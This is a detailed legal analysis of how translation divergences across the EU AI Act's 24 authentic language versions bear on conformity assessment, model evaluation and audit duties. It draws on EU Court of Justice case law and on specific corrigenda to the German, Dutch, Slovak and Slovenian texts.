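# How translation differences in AI regulation affect audits and evaluations

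## Official language versions and the testing duties of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and is binding in 24 languages. Article 19(1) of the Czech version required the users of a high-risk AI system to keep its automatically generated logs, while the English version requires the provider to keep them. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A draft of March 2026, the Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), corrects the Czech version.

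Many of the Act's duties involve checking that a system meets the legal requirements, that a model is not dangerous, or that a company's quality procedures work. English has several words for such checks (assessment, evaluation, testing, audit), and the other languages draw the distinctions differently. Companies in Prague and Dublin may therefore find different instructions in equally authoritative versions of the Act. The difference may change their legal duties, or only what they do in practice until someone notices the discrepancy.

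### Why there are 24 authentic texts

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without a national law to implement it, so the people it binds need to be able to read it. Council Regulation No 1 of 1958 lists the official languages and requires the institutions to draft regulations in all of them. The language versions are equally authentic, which means that each has the same legal force and none counts as the original. Stefaniak, in *Terminology management and terminology quality assurance*, describes them as a single legal instrument and says that all versions are presumed to have the same meaning, intent and legal effects.

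Stefaniak, who works in the European Commission's translation service, adds that 23 of the 24 versions are nevertheless translations. Yesiltuna (2026), a legal scholar who has studied the Act's terminology, therefore calls equal authenticity a "legal fiction", though one that the EU needs if its law is to apply uniformly. Lawyers must presume that the versions have the same meaning, but this presumption is not evidence that they do, and the EU Court of Justice has methods for cases in which they differ.

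### From an English draft to 24 versions

The negotiators worked on an English text. Council documents show the original language in a corner of the first page. The mark "(OR. en)" appears on the negotiated deal, the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), and on the text that went forward for adoption in May 2024, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). It also appears on translations, such as the German text of the Act's 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026). The binding versions in the Official Journal do not carry the mark.

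The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Stefaniak explains that translators at the Council and the Parliament build on the Commission's own translation of a proposal, and that each round of amendments can introduce new mistakes. The AI Act changed a good deal during this process. Parliament, for instance, replaced "user" with "deployer", the person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Yesiltuna found only one earlier use of "deployer" in EU legislation, in a non-binding recital. Translators had to find or invent equivalents, and the Dutch translators first used "exploitant" before settling on "gebruiksverantwoordelijke" (roughly, the party responsible for use).

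The Council and Parliament finished negotiating the AI Act in December 2023. On 26 January 2024 the Council presidency asked the member states' representatives to endorse the English text "subject to revision by the lawyer linguists of both institutions". These lawyers check that the language versions of a law agree with one another and follow the EU's drafting rules. Parliament voted before they had finished, approving the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of 'AI Act' approved by MEPs* (2024) reported that EU legal experts had neither translated nor validated the version used for that vote.

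The revised text came back to Parliament in April as a corrigendum, which is normally used to correct small errors. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) dates it to 16 April and describes corrections to language, numbering and cross-references. Under Rule 241 of the European Parliament's rules of procedure (2023), a corrigendum counts as approved unless a political group, or enough individual members, request a vote within 24 hours of its announcement. Nobody requested a second vote, and the final wording had passed Parliament by 24 April. The Council adopted the Act on 21 May, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2024). The Official Journal published all 24 language versions on 12 July 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

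The English wording came out of more than two years of political argument, while less than three months separate the January compromise from the April corrigendum. The contrast is smaller than those dates suggest, because translators had earlier drafts to build on. But Stefaniak describes working conditions that make some divergence likely even with more time. Comparing a draft with other languages would catch many errors, but translators can seldom do it because they are all translating the same source at once. If the source contains an inconsistency, a translator may not fix it in one language alone, since that would create a new difference between versions; whoever wrote the source has to issue a new text. National administrations can also overrule a translator's carefully chosen term. Stefaniak cites Otero Fernández, who argues that English as a source language leaves more room than French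 for translations to diverge, because it has fewer grammatical markers, such as gender.

### Corrections after publication

A corrigendum to the Act is an officially published correction of an error in one or more language versions. It is only supposed to restore what the legislature adopted, whereas the legislature uses an amendment to change the law in every language.

The Council's Legal Service sends a draft corrigendum covering only the languages concerned to the member states and Parliament. The member states have a few days to comment (eight days for the Czech draft of March 2026), and the Official Journal then publishes the corrigendum. The Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a draft dated 17 September 2025, covered nine languages, including German. The Official Journal of the European Union (2025) published the German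 corrigendum about three weeks later, on 9 October.

The Council classes all the errors corrected here as "obvious errors", whether minor or major. The September draft corrects a stray plural in the French Article 10(2) and rewrites the entire Lithuanian definition of an AI system. A Lithuanian company could reasonably doubt that the error in the definition was obvious. Whether the company could rely on the old wording until it was corrected is a separate legal question.

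### The checking duties and their dates

The Act's testing duties apply to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems are those intended for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and those in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. General-purpose models, such as those underneath chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties for these models apply to those with systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

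Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has been in force since 27 July 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

| Duty | Who performs it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment: the procedure that shows whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements (Article 43) | The provider alone for most Annex III systems; a notified body for some biometric systems and where product law calls for one | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I products) |
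| Testing during development and before sale (Article 9) | The provider | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Deployers that are public bodies or provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Audits of the provider's quality management system (Annex VII) | A notified body | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 |
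| Reporting of serious incidents with high-risk systems (Article 73) | The provider | In effect 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 |
| Model evaluation: testing a model's capabilities and behaviour (Article 55(1)(a)) | The provider of a model with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Systemic risk assessment (Article 55(1)(b)) | The provider of a model with systemic risk | As for model evaluation |
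| Reporting of serious incidents with models (Article 55(1)(c)) | The provider of a model with systemic risk | As for model evaluation |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments.

The table uses the words "in effect" because two of the articles apply on paper before they can apply in practice. The 2026 regulation postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. The article on incident reporting is in another chapter, and the article on conformity assessment procedures is in a later section of Chapter III, so on paper both have applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But both concern only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines those systems, is in the postponed Section 1. Until Article 6 takes effect, a provider's system cannot legally be classed as high-risk, so the later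 dates are the realistic ones.

Several other changes affect who checks what:

- A system already on the market before the new dates falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- Machinery has moved to the part of Annex I (Section B) where most of the Act does not apply directly, so the dates in the table concern only the products that remain in Section A.
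- For those remaining products, the assessment now also covers the provider's quality management system, with follow-up audits. The original Article 43(3) had applied only parts of Annex VII on technical documentation.
- The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, now supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems that form part of very large online platforms. Providers of high-risk systems in this group report serious incidents to the AI Office. Where such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which then acts on the Commission's behalf.

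A translation mistake in Article 55 can mislead companies now, because its duties have applied to providers of the most capable models since August 2025. A mistake in Article 9 is less urgent, because the EU still has about a year to correct it in the Official Journal before anyone has to test a high-risk system under that article.

Article 3 of the Act defines "conformity assessment" and "serious incident". These definitions tie every language version to the same description, even where the terms look different. The Act does not define "model evaluation" or "audit". Stefaniak takes from the EU institutions' joint drafting guide the principle that readers should understand an undefined term in the sense it has in the relevant legal or technical field. The field of AI testing works mostly in English, and many languages have no settled vocabulary for it, so translators had the least guidance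 on the testing terms that the Act leaves undefined.

### Four kinds of divergence

A divergence is a difference in meaning, not just wording, between language versions of the same provision. French "déployeur" and Spanish "responsable del despliegue" look different, but Article 3(4) defines both the same way, so they are not a divergence. The examples below come from the September 2025 draft, Yesiltuna, and, for Dutch and Slovenian, the Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a draft dated 12 December 2025.

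- Plain error: the German definition of a biometric categorisation system lacked the word "nicht" (not), and so covered the very systems it should have left out.
- Two source terms merged into one: German "Betreiber" stood for "deployer" and, in Article 111(2), also for "operator", the Act's collective word for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others in the supply chain.
- One source term split into several: for "benchmarks", Slovenian had "merila uspešnosti" in Article 51 and plain "merila" in recital 111, until the draft replaced both with "referenčne vrednosti".
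- A word that already has another meaning in national law: "Betreiber" was a common term in German technical law, for example for the operator of an industrial plant, before it became the Act's word for a deployer.

As the two entries for "Betreiber" show, one word can cause trouble in more than one way.

Plain errors are the easiest to find, and some are evident without comparing language versions. The Dutch recital 19 stated that online spaces are covered "because" they are not physical spaces, where the sense called for "not covered". Finding an error does not guarantee that it will be corrected quickly, however. From July 2024 to October 2025, a missing "nicht" ("not") reversed the German definition behind the Act's prohibition concerning biometric categorisation. That prohibition had applied since 2 February 2025, so it was in force in Germany for eight months before the definition was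 corrected.

Merged terms are harder to spot in a single language version, because the sentence still makes sense. A German company had no reason to suspect that "Betreiber" in Article 111(2) meant more than deployers unless it checked another version. Split terms suggest a distinction that isn't there, and they mislead careful readers most. Under the joint drafting guide, EU drafters should use the same term for the same concept and different terms for different concepts. A Slovenian auditor who knows this rule and sees two expressions will look for two things to measure.

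A correct translation can still mislead if the word already has another meaning in national law. "Betreiber" is a defensible German word for a deployer, and the Act defines it, but a compliance department may read it in the sense it has in plant-safety law and never check the definition. Stefaniak notes that EU drafters prefer newly coined terms for this reason, since readers recognise them at once as EU terms. But she cites Biel and Pytel, who found that member states frequently request a corrigendum to replace an EU term with one from national law. Corrigenda can fix plain errors, but they can also introduce a word that local lawyers already understand in a different sense.

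## How the EU Court of Justice settles differences between language versions

The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what an EU law means. Most language questions reach it through requests for preliminary rulings. A national court pauses a case, asks the Court how to read an EU provision, and then applies the answer to the case. One of the Court's Advocates General often gives a reasoned but non-binding opinion before the Court rules. Since 1967 the Court has developed its approach to differences between language versions case by case. It gives all versions the same meaning (uniform interpretation). Where their wording differs, it looks for that meaning in the purpose of the rules and in their general scheme, which is how a provision fits with the rest of the law.

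### From Van der Vecht to Posteshop

The Court of Justice held in 1967 that, in cases of doubt, nobody should read one language version in isolation from the others. The case concerned Mr Van der Vecht, who did all his work in Belgium for a Dutch company and was seriously injured when the bus taking him there crashed. Whether Dutch or Belgian insurance law applied depended on a European social security regulation. *The Multilingualism Paradox in EU Law* (Van der Jeught, 2025) explains that the Dutch version referred to an undertaking by which workers are "normally employed", which seemed to exclude a man hired only to work abroad. The French version referred to an establishment to which the worker is "normally attached", and the German and Italian versions were similar. The Court followed the meaning of these three versions.

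Advocate General Gand proposed reaching the same result more simply by treating the French text as authoritative, because the preparatory documents existed only in French. The Court did not do so. Under the Court's approach, the AI Act's English drafts may be good evidence of what the negotiators intended, but the English version does not prevail merely because it came first.

In Stauder (1969), a German entitled to subsidised butter objected to handing over a coupon with his name on it. Bajčić (2020), in *Linguistic Comparison within CJEU's Decision-Making*, reports that the German and Dutch versions of the Commission's decision required a name, while the French and Italian versions required only an "individualised" coupon. The versions were evenly split. The Court looked at what the Commission had intended and was trying to achieve, and concluded that the coupon did not have to carry a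 name.

Where the language versions of a provision diverge, courts must interpret it by its purpose and general scheme. This rule took its standard form in Bouchereau (1977). Pierre Bouchereau, a French worker in England, faced deportation after a drugs conviction, and the English court asked whether its own recommendation to deport him was a "measure" that European law restricted. The Court found that the versions used their terms so inconsistently that "no legal consequence can be based on the terminology used", and then stated the rule. Ćapeta (2009), in *Multilingual Law and Judicial Interpretation in the EU*, traces that statement through three decades of later judgments.

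Van der Vecht referred to "cases of doubt", so a company whose own language version was clear could argue that it had no doubts. Ferriere Nord, an Italian company, made this argument in a 1997 competition case. The Italian text of the treaty prohibited agreements with an anticompetitive object *and* effect, while all the other versions used *or*. The CJEU's *Multilingualism at the Court of Justice of the European Union* recounts that the Court accepted that the Italian version was clear and unambiguous, but held that this made no difference. Readers of a clear version have less reason to check the others, even though it can still differ from them.

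More recent judgments combine these points in a fixed formula. The wording of one language version cannot be the sole basis for interpreting a provision or override the other versions. The Court used this formula in Kurcums Metal (2012), a Latvian customs dispute, and again in Posteshop (2014), which concerned whether authorities could penalise misleading advertising only if it was also unlawful comparative advertising. According to IPPT's *Misleading advertising and unlawful comparative advertising are two independent infringements* (2014), the Court answered that either infringement alone was enough.

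### Why a majority of versions does not decide

All language versions have the same legal force, but the Court has refused to settle differences between them by majority. EMU Tabac (1998) concerned people in Britain who bought cigarettes in Luxembourg through an agent and wanted to pay the lower Luxembourg duty. The Danish and Greek versions of the directive clearly required buyers to transport the goods themselves. The importers argued that the Court could disregard these versions because Denmark and Greece together had only 5% of the Community's population. The Court replied that a version's weight does not depend on how many people use the language. Ćapeta adds that it does not depend on whether the version is a translation either. In Profisa (2007), the Court gave full weight to the Lithuanian text of a 1992 directive, although Lithuania had joined the EU only in 2004.

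Sometimes the Court's reading matches only one language version. The case closest to the AI Act is Inter-Environnement Bruxelles (2012), because it concerned a duty to carry out an assessment. A directive obliges authorities to assess the environmental effects of certain plans. In almost all languages, it covered plans that the law *requires* authorities to draw up. The Italian version had "previsti" (provided for), which could also include plans that the law regulates but leaves optional. Sobotta (2015), writing from experience on an Advocate General's staff, reports in *Die Mehrsprachigkeit als Herausforderung und Chance bei der Auslegung des Unionsrechts* that the Council's documents clearly supported the narrower reading, including the Italian text of the Council's own explanation. The Court nevertheless extended the duty to optional plans, because these can also seriously harm the environment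 and the directive would otherwise lose part of its practical effect. The UK Supreme Court later criticised the ruling.

The Court decided the case on the purpose of the directive, but the Italian word helped to show that the wider reading was linguistically possible. It is therefore risky to ignore a single language version of the AI Act that sets a broader testing duty, particularly if that duty would protect people better.

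In other cases the Court has rejected the version that differed from the rest. The Spanish version of the rule in Zurita García (2009) required member states to expel certain foreigners without valid papers, while every other version only allowed it. Because the Spanish version stood alone, the Court inferred that it did not express what the legislature wanted. The Court also had stronger evidence, since the rule was copied word for word from an older law in the other versions and newly written only in the Spanish one. Sobotta considers the inference from isolation alone unconvincing, and the Italian example supports him. Ćapeta's explanation fits both outcomes. She argues that the majority meaning often prevails because it usually matches the purpose of the rule, and the Court can then set the minority aside without counting versions.

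### What national courts must compare

National courts routinely interpret EU law without asking the Court of Justice. But a court whose decisions the parties cannot appeal must normally refer open questions of interpretation to it. In CILFIT (1982), Italy's Court of Cassation asked whether this duty applied even when the answer seemed obvious.

The Court allowed a narrow exception. According to the CJEU, a court of last instance may decide the point itself only if there is no reasonable doubt about the correct reading. It must also be convinced that the matter would be equally obvious to the courts of other member states and to the Court of Justice. It has to remember that all versions are equally authentic, and that interpretation "involves a comparison of the different language versions". The Court also warned that, even when all the versions agree, a legal term may have different meanings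 in EU and national law. The German term "Betreiber" is an example.

Taken literally, CILFIT required judges to compare seven language versions in 1982 and would require them to compare 24 today. Few people believe judges ever did this. Ćapeta reads the requirement as an attempt to persuade the highest courts to refer more cases, by showing them how hard it is to be certain about EU law. Van der Jeught also sees it as a way to protect the referral system, and calls the burden unreasonable.

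The Court relaxed the requirement in Consorzio Italian Management (2021), a dispute between cleaning contractors and the operator of Italy's railway network. A court of last instance no longer has to examine every language version, but it must take account of the divergences it knows about, particularly if the parties have pointed them out and the court has confirmed that they exist. Van der Jeught reads this as a two-step process. The judge first checks whether a claimed divergence is credible, which requires comparing some of the 24 texts but not all of them, and then decides whether to refer the question or answer it. He notes that the Court has not defined how much doubt is enough, and that finding divergences now seems to be mostly up to the parties.

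This arrangement works only if somebody notices the difference. In Confédération paysanne (2013), a French case about farm subsidies, the French version of one provision required "significant" harm, while all the others required only harm. The national court's question did not mention that provision. Sobotta says the difference was noticed more or less by accident, because the Advocate General's team wrote the opinion in German while the case documents were in French. A dispute over the AI Act could likewise depend on a definition or cross-reference that neither side thought to compare across languages. If nobody compares it, the court will apply its own language version.

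### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: combining the versions

In the cases above, the Court had to choose between incompatible readings. It took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned what a company must reveal about an automated decision, a subject close to AI auditing.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information, and the company objected that doing so would expose a trade secret. In 2019 a federal court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR.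 But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, considered that the company had already done enough, although the company had given CK no further information.

CK challenged this before Vienna's administrative court, which had to specify what information the company must give her. The information she had received showed very good credit, but the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite, so the court had reason to distrust what she had been told. The court's expert proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose the personal data it had used, its mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. The Vienna court asked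 the Court of Justice whether "meaningful information" included all of this.

The Court started with the word "meaningful" and found that the versions emphasised different qualities.

| Version | Word | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| French | utiles | Usefulness |
| Dutch | nuttige | Usefulness |
| Portuguese | úteis | Usefulness |
| Romanian | pertinente | Relevance |
| Spanish | significativa | Importance |
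| Polish | istotne | Importance |
| German | aussagekräftig | Both intelligibility and value |
| English | meaningful | Both intelligibility and value |

The Court held that these meanings were complementary and that the interpretation should take account of them all. On this point it followed its Advocate General, Richard de la Tour (2024), who had argued in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that information about a technical process helps people to exercise their rights only if it is comprehensible and significant to them.

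The Court then compared language versions of "logic involved". The Czech version has "postupu" (procedure) and the Polish has "zasady" (principles). Drawing on both, the Court concluded that the provision covers "all relevant information concerning the procedure and principles" by which a company uses personal data to reach a result automatically.

The Court then considered context and purpose. Article 12 of the GDPR requires companies to give information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Article 22 gives people the right to express their view on an automated decision and to contest it, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore recognised a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to a person's data. The explanation must make clear which of the person's data the company used and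 how, and a company cannot withhold it on the ground that its system is complicated.

A company cannot meet this duty by providing a formula, an algorithm or a detailed account of every step, since none of these is concise and intelligible. For profiling, the CJEU suggested the simpler approach of telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had arrived at the actual profile, rather than the favourable score it had sent to CK.

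Advocate General Richard de la Tour wanted the information to be complete enough for CK to verify its accuracy and check that the company's method led to the result. The Court was more cautious on this point. It based her right to check her personal data on the opening words of Article 15(1), and did not adopt his wider test in its answer. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case. Austria could not keep a law that, as a rule, denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

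The requirement of intelligibility would have applied even without comparing the language versions, because of Article 12, and "actually applied" follows from the purpose of the right. The clearest contribution of the comparison is the phrase "procedure and principles". The English version contains neither word, but both are in the Court's final answer and so now bind companies in Dublin as well as in Prague. Under the combined reading, information must be intelligible as well as useful, so the company cannot meet its duty by sending CK the formula. If the information only had to be useful, the formula might have satisfied an expert.

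This approach works only when the requirements in the different versions are compatible. Information can be useful, important and intelligible at the same time, but a member state cannot be both obliged to expel someone and free not to. The Court did not say that versions are always complementary, or suggest in the judgment that a company must combine every requirement found in the 24 languages.

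### How often the Court compares versions

The EU courts rarely compare language versions explicitly in their judgments. Prieto Ramos and Morales (2025), in *Interlinguistic Concordance in International Adjudication*, searched 7,117 judgments delivered between 2013 and 2020 and found explicit comparisons in 246, or 3.5%. The share was 6.2% for preliminary rulings (150 of 2,415) and 2% for cases brought directly before the EU courts (96 of 4,702). An earlier count by Baaij, cited by Bajčić, found comparisons in 4.2% of preliminary rulings between 1960 and 2010.

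Most comparisons cover only a few languages. Of the 246 judgments, 26 referred to all 24 languages, usually with a general phrase such as "all language versions", and more than half named between one and six. French appeared in 155 judgments, English in 145 and German in 132. Croatian appeared in four, Maltese in three and Irish in none, although for most of the period the EU did not translate all its legislation into Irish. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment named nine versions, more than most. The Court could easily miss a mistake in the Maltese version of the AI Act unless a party raised it.

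The judges identified an actual divergence in 179 of the 246 judgments. In 85% of these they considered both wording and purpose, and in the rest they relied on wording alone. Prieto Ramos and Morales also found that 44 of the 179 judgments, about a quarter, used the argument that most versions supported a particular reading. This is in tension with the official position. Advocate General Kokott has written that no conclusion can be drawn from the fact that most versions use a certain wording. In practice, a majority seems to serve as supporting evidence that cannot settle a case but is well worth citing.

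The same study attributed 160 of the 179 divergences to translation. The courts identified translation as the cause in only 12 of these cases, and the researchers inferred it from the reasoning in the other 148, so the total is partly a matter of judgement. Inaccurate meaning was the largest category, with 98 cases, followed by wrong terminology with 21. Only five translations had the opposite meaning. In one inaccuracy, concerning chemicals, some language versions required environmental effects to be "probable", while others required only that a substance be capable of causing them. For the AI Act, small shifts in meaning like this may matter more in court than plain errors such as the missing "nicht".

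Bajčić looked more closely at a much smaller sample, 14 judgments from 2018 that dealt with language versions. She found real comparison in only five, and the Court did not compare every version in any of them. Five may be too high a count, since she also uses one of them, Deichmann, as an example of a judgment without real comparison. In the other nine, the Court noted that the versions differed, recited its formula and turned to the purpose of the law.

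These figures count only comparisons that the judges wrote down. According to Sobotta, staff at the Court often work in several languages at once and notice differences that never reach the judgment. But Ćapeta, who spent several short periods at the Court, did not find that comparing language versions was routine there. She concludes that multilingualism has little effect on outcomes, because the Court would look to the purpose of a rule even if the EU had only one language. Her conclusion is plausible for many cases in which the Court merely recites its formula, but less convincing for Dun & Bradstreet, where the Court made the Czech and Polish words part of the duty.

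### A method for the AI Act

The case law suggests an order of steps for resolving differences between language versions, but it does not let anyone predict a ruling with confidence. According to Sobotta, the wordings of all the versions together set the range of possible meanings, and history, context and purpose narrow it. The steps below apply this approach to the AI Act and add the lesson of Dun & Bradstreet.

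1. Collect the versions. All 24 would be ideal. A workable minimum is the version used where the dispute arises, the English text, and several others from different language families, each with its published corrections. Include the definitions and cross-references on which the provision depends, since the decisive difference in Confédération paysanne was in a neighbouring rule. Machine translation is good enough for a first search, but a native speaker should check anything it turns up.

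2. Classify the divergence as a plain error, a merged term, a split term or a word with another meaning in national law. Then write out each reading as a duty: who must do what, to which system. If every reading produces the same duty, there is a difference in wording only, and the work can stop here.

3. Test each reading against context and purpose. Context includes the Act's definitions, recitals and related articles. Drafting history can help, especially with split terms. In S.P.C.M. (2009), a chemicals case, the English text had both "monomer units" and "monomeric units", and a Swedish proposal from the negotiations showed that the drafters had meant the same thing by both. Be careful with terms from other EU laws, because the Court has given "waste disposal" different meanings in two environmental directives. Purpose may not give a clear answer either. Article 1 of the AI Act aims at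 a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, which favours broad testing duties, but it also aims to support innovation, which may favour narrower ones.

4. Ask whether the readings can be combined. If a company can satisfy them all with the same test or report, and the context supports this, they may be complementary, as in Dun & Bradstreet. If they set different thresholds or place the duty on different people, they are probably alternatives, and the choice depends on step 3. The number of versions on each side is worth recording as evidence, but it does not decide the matter.

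5. State the resulting duty in one plain sentence that does not depend on a term peculiar to one language. Add how firm the conclusion is: a ruling by the Court and an official correction are firmer than a prediction from purpose. Finally, compare the duty with what someone who had read only one version would have done. If the two differ, the wording has a practical effect even though the law has only one meaning.

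## Which systems are covered and who must act

Before working out how to test its AI system, a company must establish whether the Act covers the system and whether the duty to test falls on the company rather than on a supplier or customer. Errors in several language versions change the answer to one of these questions.

Most of the evidence comes from the Council's drafts, which have no legal effect until the Official Journal of the European Union publishes them. The largest set of corrections is in the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025), a draft of 17 September 2025 that covers nine languages. The Official Journal published the German and Spanish parts unchanged on 9 October 2025, as *Berichtigung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) and *Corrección de errores del Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689*. Both have the number 2025/90802, so the other seven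 languages very probably followed on the same day. Three later drafts correct the Dutch, Slovenian, Czech and Spanish versions. Their publication is unconfirmed, so companies should check EUR-Lex, the EU's free database of legislation, before relying on either the original or the corrected wording.

### Biometric categorisation in German

A biometric categorisation system uses people's physical or behavioural features to sort them into groups, such as by apparent age or ethnic origin. The English text of Article 3(40) covers every such system "unless" it is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. Recital 16 gives an example of this exception, a filter that lets online shoppers preview a product on their faces.

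The German version had "sofern es sich um eine Nebenfunktion" (provided that it is an ancillary function) where it should have had "unless". As a result, the shopping filter met the definition, and a stand-alone camera system that guesses the ethnic origin of passers-by did not. The corrigendum corrects this by inserting "nicht" (not) before "um eine Nebenfunktion".

This fixes the main problem, but the corrected sentence still does not quite match the English. Grammatically, the new "nicht" negates only the first condition. Read literally, the German definition now covers a system that is *not* ancillary and *is* strictly necessary for technical reasons. The two conditions produce four cases:

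| Ancillary to another service? | Strictly necessary? | English | German until October 2025 | Corrected German, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Yes | No | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| No | Yes | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| No | No | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The old German text led to the opposite result from the English in every case, while the corrected text leads to the same result as the English in two. The bottom row matters most because it describes the typical commercial categorisation system, which is a product in its own right and is not strictly necessary for technical reasons.

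A court would be unlikely to accept the literal reading. The exclusion exists for minor features of other services, and excluding a stand-alone system for being technically unnecessary would make no sense. Most German readers will probably take "nicht" to apply to both conditions together, which gives the English meaning. Uniform interpretation leads to the English result both before and after the correction, but before the correction, a German reader had to check another language version to find it.

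The legal consequences depend on what the system infers. Article 5 prohibits systems that categorise individuals to infer certain sensitive characteristics, such as race or political opinions. Annex III classes other categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics as high-risk, so the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, in some cases with a notified body. Article 50(3) requires deployers to inform the people exposed to a categorisation system. Under the old German text, the camera company could conclude that these rules did not apply to it, while the maker of the shopping filter had to check whether each of them applied to its product.

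### Online spaces in Dutch

The AI Act's prohibition on police use of live facial recognition applies only in "publicly accessible spaces", a term that Recital 19 explains. The Dutch version of the recital included online spaces, with the wording "vallen onder het toepassingsgebied" (fall within the scope). The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025), a draft dated 12 December 2025, changes this to "vallen niet onder" (do not fall within).

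Under the uncorrected wording, a Dutch police force could run live facial recognition on a public video stream only if it met one of the narrow exceptions to the prohibition and first completed a fundamental rights impact assessment. The prohibition does not cover the stream under the corrected wording.

This case is easier than the German one, because the error is in a recital and recitals cannot override the articles they explain. Article 3(44) defines a publicly accessible space as a physical place. The Dutch sentence includes online spaces because they are not physical, so an attentive reader would suspect a mistake without opening another version. The Court's method leaves online spaces outside the prohibition.

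### The computing threshold in Irish, Slovak and Swedish

Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations with decimal numbers), according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, on the Commission's information site. The September draft corrects Article 51(2) in Irish, Slovak and Swedish.

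The Irish version had the correct number but wrote it with a caret, as "10^25", which the draft replaces with the usual raised exponent. In Slovak and Swedish, the sentences before and after correction are identical as plain text, which does not preserve raised characters, so the change must be to the formatting. Most likely, these two versions printed the exponent on the line, as "1025". The Slovak correction leaves a grammatical mistake in the same sentence, where a feminine adjective describes a masculine noun.

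A threshold of 1,025 operations would be far too low. Fitting a straight line to points by ordinary least squares takes about two multiplications and four additions per point, so fitting one to 171 points takes 1,026 operations, which is already over the threshold. The true threshold of 10^25 is about 9.8 × 10^21 times larger. A laptop doing a hundred billion operations a second would pass 1,025 in about ten nanoseconds but would need about 3.2 million years to reach 10^25.

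A fitted line is not a general-purpose AI model, so Article 51 would not apply to it. But every general-purpose model would exceed 1,025 operations, so the presumption would cover them all. Under the Slovak text that the Council of the European Union prepared for adoption in May 2024, each provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and would face the duties on model evaluation and systemic risk. Providers of open-source models would also lose their exemption from some documentation duties, because it does not cover models with systemic risk.

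A court could reject this reading without comparing many language versions. Article 52 allows a provider to argue that a model over the threshold "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, which makes sense only if the threshold picks out a small group of models. If every general-purpose model met the presumption, the Act's distinction between ordinary models and those with systemic risk would serve no purpose. The duty is the same in Slovak and Swedish as in English, and it is hard to imagine a developer of AI models being misled.

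### High-impact capabilities

The computing threshold is only a shortcut for identifying models with systemic risk. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the evaluator must establish with suitable technical tools. *Recital 111*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the English text, describes high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 3(64) makes this description a binding definition, so a provider must compare its model with the most advanced ones.

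The Slovenian version had "zmogljivosti z visoko učinkovitostjo" (capabilities with high efficiency) in recitals 111 and 112 and in Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model. The December draft replaces this with "zmogljivosti z velikim vplivom" (capabilities with great impact). The draft does not list Article 51, which suggests that the article already had the right phrase. The Slovak text, in a closely related language, also refers to great impact.

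The Slovenian correction contains a mistake. Its first item replaces the phrase about high efficiency throughout recital 111, but its fifth item, which corrects the word for "benchmarks" in a sentence from the same recital, still includes that phrase. If the Official Journal published both items as drafted, the fifth would restore the phrase that the first had removed.

The German wording is a more serious problem, because it is in the operative article. Article 51 refers to "Fähigkeiten mit hohem Wirkungsgrad", but Article 3(64) defines "Fähigkeiten mit hoher Wirkkraft" (capabilities with great effect). In engineering, "Wirkungsgrad" means efficiency, the ratio of useful output to energy input. The German version thus has two terms for one English term, and Article 51 uses the one that the Act does not define. The October 2025 corrigendum makes three German corrections but does not change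 this wording, and none of the three later drafts concerns German.

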